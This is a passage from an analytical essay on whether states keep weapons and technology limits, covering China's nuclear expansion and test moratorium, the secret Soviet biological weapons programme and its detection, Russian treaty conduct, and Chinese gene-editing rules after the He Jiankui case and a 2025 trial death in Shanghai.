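The Pentagon has predicted since 2021 that China will have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. It appears to simply extend the yearly growth between 2019 and 2023 to the end of the decade. The same calculation gave 1,500 warheads by 2035, a figure the Pentagon published in 2022 and has since dropped.

Recent growth has been much slower. SIPRI estimates that China added 90 warheads in 2023 and 100 in 2024, but only about 20 in 2025. China would have to add about 76 a year to get from 620 at the start of 2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* notes that the Pentagon also reported a slowdown in 2024, without giving a reason.

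Nuclear material could limit growth beyond 1,000 warheads, though Zhang thinks it is less of a constraint than many analysts assume. China is building two fast-breeder reactors that, by some estimates, could together produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. The government insists they are for civilian use, and the project is running late. China has not reported its stock of separated civilian plutonium to the IAEA since 2017, which makes any diversion harder to notice.

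American officials often make larger claims. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as expecting the stockpile to at least triple by 2035. President Trump said in October 2025 that China would be "even" with the United States and Russia within five years. Parity that soon is very unlikely, because the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and Russia about 4,400. Even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be less than half of either total.

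### Four explanations for the expansion

Zhang thinks China's leaders have always shaped their nuclear force around whichever country they saw as the main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and the United States was almost an ally, so it hardly mattered that few Chinese missiles could reach American cities. After 2011 Beijing began to see the United States as its main adversary. American missile defences and precision weapons now threatened a force that China had designed for a different enemy. Xi's government decided the size of the new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016. In this account, China needed many more weapons to meet the same standard as before.

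Tong Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that military needs are the main reason for China's nuclear expansion. He argues that American capabilities improved gradually, and that China did not expand its force much when Ronald Reagan announced a missile defence programme in 1983 or when George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. Silos are also a poor answer to missile defence, since decoys or manoeuvrable missiles would cost less. Senior Chinese experts had been saying that the existing force was largely adequate, and many still did not understand the military reasons for the expansion. When foreign researchers found the silos, state media dismissed them as windmills. If the government had only been responding to an American threat, it could have said so and put pressure on Washington.

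Zhang's account can answer some of these points. China had little reason to react to Reagan's programme if it regarded the United States as a near-ally. Silos do little against missile defence, but Zhao himself grants that large numbers of them help to prevent a disarming first strike. The Chinese experts' surprise is harder to explain. It suggests that a few people at the top decided without the specialists who would normally have worked out what the force needed.

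Zhao attributes the decision to Xi. He thinks Xi expected growing hostility from Washington and believed a stronger arsenal would make the United States accept China's rise and its political system. Xi also removed limits that earlier leaders had placed on the army's nuclear plans, while policymaking became more secretive. This resembles what Way and Weeks expect of personalist rule, in which few colleagues can object to the leader's wishes.

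Status is a third possible reason. Deng said in 1988 that without the bomb China could not have been called an influential major power. Jiang and his successor, Hu Jintao, both wanted a missile force that matched China's standing, and in 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of that standing. All of these leaders shared this motive, so it cannot by itself explain why the expansion came under Xi. It may still have contributed, because a force meant to match China's standing has to grow as the country becomes more powerful.

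Greater wealth made China's nuclear expansion possible but did not determine when it began. The simplest explanation for the expansion is that China can now afford more weapons, as realists would expect. Zhao observes that China used to introduce new weapons step by step but has now built three silo fields at once. A poor country could hardly have done that alongside new submarines, satellites and a modern conventional army. But China was already about seven times richer per head in 2008 than in 1985, and no comparable expansion followed.

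These explanations overlap, since Xi's view of the United States is part of both Zhang's account and Zhao's, but they predict different things. If Zhang is right, the buildup should level off once China's leaders are confident that enough missiles would survive an attack, and new American defences should restart it. If status or Xi's preferences matter more, the arsenal should keep growing past that point. According to Adevărul's *Planurile nucleare ale Chinei pentru 2026*, Zhao thinks China already has a solid ability to strike back, so the next few years will be a fairly good test of these predictions.

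The kinds of weapons China builds would also help show what its arsenal is for. The US Department of Defense believes China is probably developing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons for limited strikes on military targets. A force meant only to retaliate against cities has little need for them. A change of leader or a long economic slump would help separate Xi's influence from the effect of China's wealth. Records of the decisions made in 2015 and 2016 would be the best evidence, but they are secret.

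The slowdown in 2025 would count as self-restraint only if China paused deliberately. China may instead be getting close to the force it wanted, or corruption and delays may be holding it back.

### Nuclear testing since 1996

China carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, less than 3 percent of the combined American and Soviet total. It then stopped testing and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which cannot enter into force until both of them and several other countries do.

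If China has kept to this moratorium, that is the best evidence in its nuclear record for restraint after growth. Its average income has risen about eightfold since 1996, and it has announced no further tests. The moratorium also restricts what China can develop, because a substantially new warhead would probably need testing. But China accepted the moratorium while still poor, after its scientists had completed the designs it uses today and the United States had stopped testing in 1992.

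The United States now says that China broke the moratorium. For several years the State Department had only expressed concern about activity at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test with an explosive yield on 22 June 2020. He also accused it of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. China's ambassador called the accusation "completely groundless".

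The treaty's organization runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected two small seismic events near Lop Nur that day. The organization said it could not determine their cause with confidence. The events were far below the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT, the level at which the network can reliably identify a nuclear explosion and about one-thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's power. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors earthquakes and explosions, said the data did not rule out a small natural earthquake.

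The American government has not published further evidence. The charge may be true, but the government also had a reason to make it, since in October 2025 Trump had ordered American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries (Gulf News, *Trump hails lowered 10% tariff, rare earth deal with Xi*). Satellite images show at least one new tunnel, drilling rigs and about a dozen new buildings at Lop Nur. Kristensen and colleagues think this construction is significant but does not prove that China plans to test.

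Monitors could probably identify a large Chinese test, but they might never be able to prove or disprove one with a yield of a few tons. Inspectors could look for evidence on the ground only if the treaty were in force. Until then, outsiders can confirm that China has stopped large tests but have to take its word about very small ones.

### Why China declines arms talks

No treaty now limits the three largest nuclear arsenals. New START, which held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. China has never accepted a limit on its arsenal. It calls three-way negotiations "unfair, unnecessary and impractical" and says the United States and Russia, which have most of the world's nuclear weapons, should make large cuts first. In 2024 it proposed that the nuclear powers promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first.

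At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no date and did not mention negotiations to reduce arsenals. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports that Xi also proposed a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis.

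China's argument about numbers is reasonable up to a point. Equal cuts would leave China much weaker than the United States and Russia, and a treaty that froze all three arsenals would make its inferiority permanent. Secrecy also protects a small force, because an enemy that doesn't know where the weapons are can't be sure of destroying them all.

Both points are weakening. China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, although it has far fewer warheads. The United States and Russia are unlikely to make the cuts China wants while a third arsenal grows without limits. As China's force becomes harder to destroy, it has less need for secrecy.

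China could take some useful steps without reducing its arsenal. It could announce missile tests in advance, explain what it means by a minimum force or resume the arms control consultations with the United States that it suspended in April 2024. The Department of Defense says that China has justified refusing to discuss such measures by citing its no-first-use policy and American policy on Taiwan. Zhao explains that Chinese officials want the political relationship to improve before they discuss nuclear weapons. China did warn Washington before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. It also has a standing agreement with Russia to give notice of some launches, but by the end of 2025 it had not made a similar agreement with the United States.

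## The Soviet biological weapons programme: a ban signed and secretly broken

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, which spread germs or toxins. For most of the next two decades it secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In the same years it kept most of the limits in its nuclear agreements. Whether other countries could detect cheating mattered a great deal. Satellites and later inspectors could check the nuclear limits, but satellites cannot see what a laboratory is growing.

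### A treaty without inspections

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons. Britain had already proposed an international ban. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site checks.

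The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, but lets them work with dangerous germs for peaceful or protective purposes. Cross (2021) writes that American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept on-site checks, and that the American negotiator called the treaty a "gentleman's agreement". The treaty now has 189 members but still no binding system of verification (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Armes biologiques*, 2026). Members only exchange voluntary yearly declarations.

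Biological research and production are also harder to inspect than nuclear fuel. Argentine and Brazilian inspectors can measure the uranium in each other's countries and compare it with the records. But a laboratory can grow large quantities of bacteria from a tiny sample, and it can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon.

### Expansion under Biopreparat

The Soviet programme began in 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the ban, the Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a huge expansion. Its main purpose was to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier, hardier and resistant to vaccines and antibiotics. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a new organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine agency but answered to the military.

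Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. A review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a 2012 history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the whole programme's total at 65,000 over its 65 years. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Alibek gives a similar number in *Biohazard*, his memoir of his time as Biopreparat's deputy chief. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

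The weapons were less advanced than the research. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents for use in weapons, but the stockpile still contained only strains that had not been genetically engineered. Bombers would have had to deliver them, and Alaska was the only part of the United States they could reach. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of a germ warhead on an intercontinental missile, and concluded the likely targets were Europe and China.

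### Why Soviet leaders wanted the programme

The Soviet Union broke the ban even though it had grown richer. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output per head roughly doubled between 1950 and 1973. In spring 1971 Brezhnev told a Party congress that the main task of the new five-year plan was a substantial rise in living standards. His government approved an expansion of the biological weapons programme the same year, and the programme continued after growth slowed in the mid-1970s.

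The Soviet Union did benefit from economic ties abroad. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, in 1971 that the country needed the capitalists' "credits, their agriculture, and their technology" while it continued its military programmes. But it would lose these benefits only if other countries discovered the breach, so Brezhnev had a reason to keep the programme secret but not necessarily to stop it. Solingen's theory would predict little restraint anyway, because Soviet rulers relied far more on state industry and the military than on exporters.

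The records of the decision are still classified. Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs it largely from interviews with former Biopreparat scientists, who did not have access to the highest-level discussions. The book gives a central role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov apparently saw that the military would pay for it to catch up. Ovchinnikov is quoted as saying that nobody would fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the remark may be apocryphal.

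Ovchinnikov's ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Some officers thought germ weapons were ineffective and that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. Smirnov could now use genetic engineering to argue against them. Military planners also feared American nuclear superiority and a war with China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969. Brezhnev left most military decisions to the defence ministry, so few people could object.

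The KGB, the Soviet security service, told many of the scientists in compulsory briefings that the United States was also breaking the ban by continuing its germ weapons work, and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials would have known this was false. But military intelligence had often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the generals get money for new weapons.

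American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent claim that the United States was secretly continuing its weapons programme. Officials in Washington learned of the operation in early 1971, and it ended by mid-year.

Historians disagree about how much damage this did, and Leitenberg appears on both sides. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), his book with Zilinskas suggested that the false stories may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the operation had not affected the decision to violate the convention, citing interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists. He added that Central Committee papers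 from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, though those papers are weak evidence about a decision made fifteen years earlier. Even if Soviet leaders believed in 1971 that the Americans were cheating, that hardly explains why they continued their own programme for the next twenty years, when their spies never located an American one.

Zilinskas also lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret as a reason for the decision. This is his inference, since no available document shows that Soviet leaders weighed the risk of discovery.

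### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began to die of anthrax in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock, and Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. Posters warned people not to eat uninspected meat, and guards at checkpoints confiscated and burned it. The KGB took the hospital records. American intelligence suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

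The official story convinced some capable outsiders. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how the CIA consulted the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who found the agency's evidence unconvincing. In 1988, after Soviet doctors had presented their account in the United States, he called the meat explanation "completely plausible". But he kept asking to visit the city, and after the Soviet Union collapsed he led research trips there in 1992 and 1993.

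Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, worked out where the victims had probably been when they were infected, often a week or more before they fell ill. They used interviews, gravestones, notes that pathologists had kept from the autopsies, and a list of the dead that the government had drawn up to compensate families. Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace were both known, 60 had lived, worked or attended army classes in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

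The movements of five army reservists helped to date the leak. They lived and worked outside the strip but started a daytime course at a base inside it on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day and seldom did so again that month. Meselson and his colleagues, who identified 66 deaths, concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April and drifted over the city.

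The study could not establish what the laboratory had been making. It estimated that between a few milligrams and almost a gram of spores had escaped, which could have come from permitted defensive research. American analysts thought pounds of anthrax must have escaped, and Alibek said the compound produced it on an industrial scale. People involved in the programme later explained that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter.

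The accident did not end the programme. Boris Yeltsin, then Party chief in Sverdlovsk, later said that the head of the KGB had asked the defence minister to scrap the facilities, but that the military moved the laboratories to another region. A new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Soviet officials had reacted similarly in 1937, when they moved a germ weapons institute to an island after one of its researchers carried plague to Moscow and three people died. In both cases the government recognized the danger to its own citizens but continued the work elsewhere, which is strong evidence against the idea that fear of an accident leads to restraint.

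### Defectors, an admission and failed inspections

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed a weapons programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Western agencies had collected evidence of it for years, but their governments acted only when a senior insider came forward.

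Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, but Politburo papers show that he knew about it. The National Security Archive has published a translation of a memo about it that he received in May 1990. His power was limited, however. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to him and the Politburo, and that he was losing control of the country at the time.

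Gorbachev let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes how long negotiations gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials closed the plague laboratories to the visitors, citing quarantine rules. At another, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said a milling machine was for grinding salt.

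Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told President George Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true, and admitted publicly in May that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let one another visit their non-military biological sites, and to discuss military sites later. Western teams visited four Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. At three, they found signs of earlier weapons work, including chambers for testing germ clouds and space for weapon-filling lines.

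The arrangement had serious weaknesses. Rules drafted in 1994 limited each visit to two days. The Russians defined a site by its legal owner, so they could close off neighbouring buildings that belonged to another organization. They also insisted on visits in return. The drug company Pfizer, worried about its commercial secrets, let Russian inspectors into its plants only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the drug industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a proposed verification system for the whole convention.

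The talks had lapsed by 1996 without a visit to any Russian military laboratory. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure. Kelly writes that all three governments lost the resolve to continue, and that the United States never answered the last Russian letter. Western aid did help convert many of the civilian sites, and outsiders could see the new work there.

### Nuclear agreements and the Krasnoyarsk radar

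The Soviet Union behaved better under the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements. The first ones, signed in 1972, capped missile launchers and limited missile defences. Each side used satellites to check on the other and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Soviet Union had to dismantle old launchers as it added new submarines. When it fell 41 launchers behind in 1976, it admitted the delay and caught up within months.

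Both countries then largely kept to the numerical limits of a second agreement, signed in 1979, although it never entered into force. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of encrypting data from missile tests and of developing a type of missile the agreement banned. Moscow said the missile was only a modernized version of an older one. Satellites could not easily settle these disputes.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further. It abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and provided for inspections of bases and factories. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. But in 1990 it emerged that the Soviet declarations had omitted missiles of a banned type, which Moscow had supplied to some of its Eastern European allies without telling the Americans.

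The clearest Soviet breach of a nuclear agreement was a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward, so that neither could use them to direct a nationwide defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union began building in the late 1970s, was about thirty storeys high, stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The arms control specialist Michael Krepon, drawing on an account by two Soviet insiders, explains in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that a permitted site in the far north would have been much harder and more expensive to build on. Officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

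American satellites spotted the Soviet radar in 1983. In a 1986 internal note, a Soviet official acknowledged that it contradicted the ABM Treaty, but Moscow did not change its public account. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a Soviet paper, responded to American complaints by pointing to a new American radar in Greenland. In 1988 the United States declared that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet radar was dismantled, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

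In October 1989, Shevardnadze conceded to the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). Demolition began the following May (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

Pasechnik defected in the same month as Shevardnadze's speech. For the next two years, the government that had admitted to the radar kept denying the germ programme. The country's wealth, type of government and leaders were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. The radar was visible to satellites, but Moscow could still hope to hide the laboratories. This contrast is the best evidence that Soviet compliance depended on the chance of being caught.

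### Did the risk of discovery make the difference?

The Krasnoyarsk radar is also a problem for this explanation, because Soviet leaders must have known that satellites would see it. They seem to have expected to win an argument about its purpose, or at least to suffer little if they lost. They gave up the radar when the Americans made it an obstacle to a treaty that Gorbachev wanted, so detection worked only because the Soviets also had something to lose.

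The nuclear agreements also gave Moscow more than the biological convention did. They limited American missiles, whereas the United States had already destroyed its germ weapons by the time the convention took effect and had none left to bargain with. Soviet leaders may have kept to the nuclear limits partly because the Soviet Union would have suffered if the agreements had collapsed.

Governments also choose which checks to accept. The Soviet government approved the expansion of its biological weapons programme before it signed the convention, and it would probably have refused to sign if the convention had required real inspections. Requiring inspections might not have stopped the programme, but a refusal would at least have warned other countries.

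The United States, by comparison, gave up its germ weapons with no treaty in force and no inspectors, so fear of being caught cannot explain its decision. The prevailing view in Washington was that the weapons had little military use for a country with a large nuclear arsenal. Some Soviet officers thought the same about their own weapons, but Smirnov and Ovchinnikov prevailed over them. The American case shows that a government can restrain itself without inspection, at least when it does not much want the weapon.

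American compliance was not perfect either. The CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order, as a Senate investigation revealed in 1975. In 2001 American journalists revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government called the work defensive, but some arms control experts thought it broke the convention.

Other democracies have deceived their partners about nuclear weapons. In the 1960s Israel hid the reprocessing plant beneath its Dimona reactor from American visitors. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Democracy can make such secrets harder to keep, though it does not reliably prevent the deception. A legislature and a free press exposed the American activities within a few years. Soviet journalists could not openly question the Sverdlovsk story until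 around 1990, eleven years after the deaths.

### Russia under the chemical and biological treaties

Russia's later conduct supports the same mixed conclusion. Routine inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, whose flights American intelligence had detected. Russia denied the charge and deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Krepon guesses that Russian generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away. The United States had detected this violation, as it had the one at Krasnoyarsk, but this time it had no agreement to offer or withhold that Moscow wanted badly enough to comply.

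The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have inspectors. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tons under their supervision in 2017. Less than six months later, someone used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent that Russia had never declared, to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. A similar agent poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks. The United States has also accused it of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. If these accusations are right, Russia kept undeclared chemical weapons after destroying its declared stockpile.

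Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission about the biological weapons programme. Zilinskas writes that since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have insisted that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. The defence ministry's three main biological institutes remain closed to foreigners. The US government says Russia has an offensive programme but has not published proof. Satellite images show new buildings at one of the institutes, near Moscow, but not what scientists do inside.

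Moscow makes similar accusations against the West. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said, without offering documentary evidence, that a network of more than 300 Western laboratories was violating the convention. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* reports similar complaints about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. In June 2026 the outgoing American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, released material about some 40 laboratories there that had studied pathogens. Such research is legal unless its purpose is to make weapons. The UN Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation in 2022, and the convention has no inspectors who could settle the question in either country.

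## Human gene editing in China: strict rules after a scandal

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies. The scientist had concealed his work from the government, whereas in the Soviet case the government itself had concealed a weapons programme. Within little more than two years, China had imprisoned him and made what he did a specific crime.

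Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. Most medical uses alter cells in a patient's body, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. Editing an early embryo is called heritable editing because the change can reach every cell of the future child, including eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations.

### A ban with weak penalties

China had banned heritable editing fifteen years before the scandal. In 2003 researchers reported a pregnancy in China from an experimental technique that moves the nucleus from one egg to another. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a comparison of national rules on fertility treatment, says the health ministry quickly issued guidelines against the technique. The guidelines also forbade gene editing to treat infertility. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites a broader clause prohibiting changes to the genes of human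 eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction.

Scientists could still edit embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days if they did not implant them. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team in Guangzhou became the first to edit human embryos, using ones that could not have developed into babies. Many Western scientists objected, while Qiu Renzong, a leading Chinese bioethicist, defended the work as basic research.

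The ban on implanting edited embryos had little force. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, explain that it appeared in administrative rules, which often punished violations with only a warning or public criticism. Hospital ethics committees were supposed to catch forbidden projects, but their members often had other jobs in the same hospital and no relevant training. No authority clearly supervised the committees.

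### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, began his gene-editing project in June 2016. According to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), he raised the money himself and used a forged ethics certificate to recruit eight couples in which only the man had HIV. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so he had others take blood tests in the men's place. Two women became pregnant. One had twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, and the other had one baby in 2019.

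He said he wanted to make the children resistant to HIV. The virus commonly enters white blood cells through a protein made by the CCR5 gene. Some people of European descent have a version of the gene that lacks 32 letters of DNA, which gives them some protection. His team injected embryos with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen spot. When a cell repairs the cut, it often adds or loses a few letters, which can disable the gene.

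Wang and Yang (2019), who edit genes at Chinese institutes, objected in *Gene-edited babies* that the children had nothing to gain, since fertility clinics can already help a man with HIV to have healthy children. The team also had not reproduced the natural 32-letter deletion. Nana had new changes in both copies of the gene, while Lulu had a 15-letter deletion in one copy and a normal second copy. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* adds that the team could have frozen the embryos and tested the same changes in other cells first.

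The procedure was also dangerous. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place or delete long stretches of it. It can also leave an embryo with a mixture of edited and unedited cells, so testing a few cells cannot show that the rest are healthy. The immune system normally uses CCR5, and mice without it are more vulnerable to several viruses.

### The prison sentence and the new laws

Investigators in Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had evaded supervision for fame and profit. His university dismissed him. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). One colleague received two years and another a suspended 18-month sentence.

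The court convicted all three of practising medicine without a licence. In *Chinese Bioethicists* (Center for Genetics and Society), a group of Chinese specialists noted that the ethical wrongs the court listed broke administrative rules but no civil or criminal law. A licensed doctor who had done the same thing might therefore have avoided prison. The government has since added several layers of rules.

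| Rule | Who must obey it | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, Article 1009 (2021) | Anyone doing medical or scientific research on human genes or embryos | Civil courts | No fixed penalty; injured people can sue |
| Criminal Law, as amended (2021) | Anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo | Police, prosecutors and courts | Up to seven years in prison |
| Ethics-review measures (2023) | Hospitals, universities and research institutes | Mainly health and education authorities | Disciplinary action and penalties under other laws |
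| Ethical guidelines (2024) | Researchers who edit human genes | Ethics committees, when they review projects | None of their own |
| State Council regulation (2026) | Any organization or person testing new biomedical technologies on people | National and local health authorities | For banned research, fines of 1 to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times larger illegal gains; research bans of up to life; loss of medical licences |

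The Civil Code article is very general. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* summarizes it as requiring such research to follow state rules and not to endanger health, offend morals or harm the public interest. The criminal offence is much more specific. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* quotes its wording, which covers implanting an edited embryo but not editing one in a laboratory. China Daily's *China ups IPR protection, lowers criminal liability age in new law amendment* gives the maximum sentence as seven years. Only especially serious cases can bring more than three years, so someone who repeated the experiment might serve no longer than He Jiankui did.

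The 2023 measures extended ethics review and focused more on new techniques such as gene editing. The 2024 guidelines call any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed" for now. They leave room for considering it once scientists have resolved the safety problems and society broadly agrees. Zou and colleagues find the guidelines' tone more favourable to innovation than that of earlier policy.

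The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), in force since May 2026, allows only top-tier hospitals to run trials of new biomedical technologies. A hospital's own scientific and ethics committees approve a trial, and the hospital then has five working days to file it with the national health authority. A trial does not need that authority's approval to start, but the authority can suspend or end one it considers risky.

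The regulation is also meant to help the industry grow. It lets some advanced therapies reach the market without being registered as drugs, according to Morgan Lewis' *China's Order 818* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* (2025) calls the regulation both a "powerful engine" and a "sensitive brake".

### A child's death in Shanghai

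*Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that He Jiankui is still the only scientist known to have implanted edited human embryos. This is weak evidence that the new laws work, because he publicized his own results and a more discreet scientist might not. A Shanghai trial that edited a living child's genes, which is legal in China, was a better test of enforcement.

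In 2023 the parents of a girl with a rare developmental disorder asked the neuroscientist Qiu Zilong for a custom gene-editing treatment. City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study* reports what official investigators later found. The family contributed 5.3 million yuan to the research and gave team members money and gifts worth about another 1.06 million. The ethics committee of Xinhua Hospital approved the trial in January 2025 without the extra safety material it had requested. Qiu's team did not promptly tell the doctor in charge about warning signs in monkeys. The six-year-old girl received the injection on 24 March and died a week later.

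The hospital's ethics committee concluded within days that the treatment had killed her. In September 2025 the district health department fined the hospital about $3,600, but neither the doctors nor their institutions made the death public. Qiu's team then published its animal research in *Nature* without mentioning her. Retraction Watch's *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (2026), a joint investigation with *Science*, made the death public in July 2026.

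Heavier penalties followed in November 2026, when Shanghai authorities dismissed Qiu and a colleague, barred both from state research programmes for five years and demoted the doctor in charge. According to Știrile ProTV's *Doi cercetători chinezi, concediați după moartea unei fetițe de șase ani*, users of a Chinese medical website thought the penalties were too lenient and asked why nobody faced criminal charges.

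The officials who imposed the small fine already knew about the death, so publicity probably explains most of the difference. Other cases may have gone unnoticed. Hindustan Times' *China finds ethical flaw in gene-editing trial that led to child's death* mentions two more deaths, in trials of therapies from two biotech companies, that became known only after the July report. Trials that doctors start themselves, without approval from the drug regulator, have enrolled more than 30,000 people in China since 2015.

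The 2026 regulation would have made the Shanghai trial riskier for the hospital. It forbids charging participants and requires hospitals to suspend a trial after a severe adverse reaction and report the outcome. The minimum fine for testing a treatment on people without adequate evidence of safety is now 500,000 yuan, about twenty times what the hospital paid. But hospital committees like the one that failed in Shanghai still do the first review.

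Specialists disagree about how far the problem goes. Joy Zhang, who studies Chinese science at the University of Kent, told McCarthy that the Shanghai case was more worrying than He Jiankui's because it involved established scientists at a prestigious university. Yanzhong Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations feared it might be "the tip of the iceberg". Calvin Ho, a law professor at Monash University, was more hopeful that the new safeguards would make institutions more careful. In China, Qiu Renzong also compared the case with He Jiankui's, according to Novosti's *Radili ekperiment o genskoj terapiji na devojčici (6)*.

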